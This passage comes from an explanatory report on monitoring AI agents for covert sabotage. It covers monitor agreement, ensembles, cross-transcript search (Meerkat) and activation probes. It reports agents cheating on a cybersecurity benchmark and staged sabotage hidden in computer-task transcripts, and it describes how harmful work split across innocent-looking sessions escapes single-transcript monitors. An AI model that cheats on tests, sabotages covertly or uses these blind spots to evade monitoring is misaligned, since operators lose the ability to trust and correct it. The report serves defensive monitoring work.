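If two monitors each miss 30% of sabotage, their expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With correlated misses as above, both are right in 61.6% of cases and both are wrong in 21.6%, so their observed agreement is 0.616 + 0.216 = 0.832 and the measure is 0.6. An operator could calculate the measure from a set of planted cases.

For real monitors, Abbasi and colleagues report that the Llama and Claude versions of their judge agreed with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa also counts the sessions that both judged correctly, so it doesn't measure how much their misses overlap.

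*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, though a vote that gives weak and strong models equal weight can also fall short of the best one. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Similarly, if a flag from any one of 15 independent monitors were enough, they would catch nearly all sabotage, but with 5% false-positive rates they would also flag 54% of honest sessions.

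### Searching many transcripts together

Every method so far scores one transcript at a time, but some evidence, such as an agent's use of the stricter filter in every load, exists only across transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a system that looks for such patterns. Meerkat groups similar transcripts into nested clusters, then gives the clusters and a description of the misconduct to a language-model agent. This agent reads selected transcripts, compares them and scores each one for whether it belongs to a harmful set.

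One test hid six transcripts among 120 or 600. Each of the six looked innocent, but together they served a harmful project. The figures are for Qwen3.5 and show average precision, which is 1 if all the harmful transcripts rank first and close to their share of the collection if the ranking is random.

| Collection | One transcript at a time | Agent without clusters | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, 6 of 120 | 0.125 | 0.632 | 0.837 |
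| Cyberattack, 6 of 600 | 0.011 | 0.456 | 0.098 |
| Biological misuse, 6 of 120 | 0.054 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Biological misuse, 6 of 600 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.142 |

Reading the transcripts together clearly helped, but clustering helped less reliably. Across these collections and two models, the best alternative method beat Meerkat in four of eight comparisons. On the hardest cyberattack collection, using 13 times as many reasoning tokens raised the share of runs that beat guessing from 10% to 50%, though each setting had only ten runs.

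The benefit was small where single transcripts already contained most of the evidence. Meerkat was tested on 403 transcripts of agents doing computer tasks, in collections where half the transcripts contained covert sabotage. Its average precision was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a monitor that read the transcripts separately. Results were nearly perfect on nine of the 17 tasks, but the AUROC was only 0.37 on a task that involved checking attendance records.

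Meerkat also found real misconduct. Among 464 successful runs on a cybersecurity benchmark, it found 16 in which the agent had cheated, about four times the rate in earlier audits. It found that the developers' software for the top entry on a leaderboard for coding agents had given the agent files containing correct answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that mentioned these files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%.

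Comparing transcripts also increases the chance of false alarms. The pipeline's 100,000 sessions form about five billion pairs. If one honest pair in a million looked suspicious by coincidence, the search would produce about 5,000 false alarms. There would be fewer if the operator compared only sessions with a reason to be grouped, such as a shared agent or customer.

### What each option requires

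| Option | Labelled cases | Access to activations | Computation | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | No | At least one model call per transcript | A good description of misconduct |
| Trained text detector | Usually thousands | No | Low for small detectors | Similar tools and faults in training and use |
| Activation probe | A few for simple concepts, perhaps many thousands for sabotage | Yes | Very low | New training for each model |
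| Several monitors | Enough to measure shared errors | No | Rises with each monitor | Models that make different mistakes |
| Search across transcripts | None | No | High | Evidence spread over several sessions |

Each option also needs labelled cases to measure its recall and honest sessions to set its threshold. An operator with ten known saboteurs would have to train a text detector mostly on staged sabotage, and Abbasi and colleagues' results suggest that the detector might learn to recognise the staging. If the company runs its own agent, a probe uses little enough compute to check every step and can pass the most suspicious sessions to a judge. The probe and the judge use different evidence, so their errors may overlap less than those of two judges, but the operator would have to measure the overlap.

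A company that rents its agent usually cannot read its agent's activations, so it would depend on the provider to run a probe. *AgentDecept* instead replays the sessions of Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes that model. The probe reads how the open model represents the transcript, which may reveal that a statement is false but cannot directly show what the agent intended.
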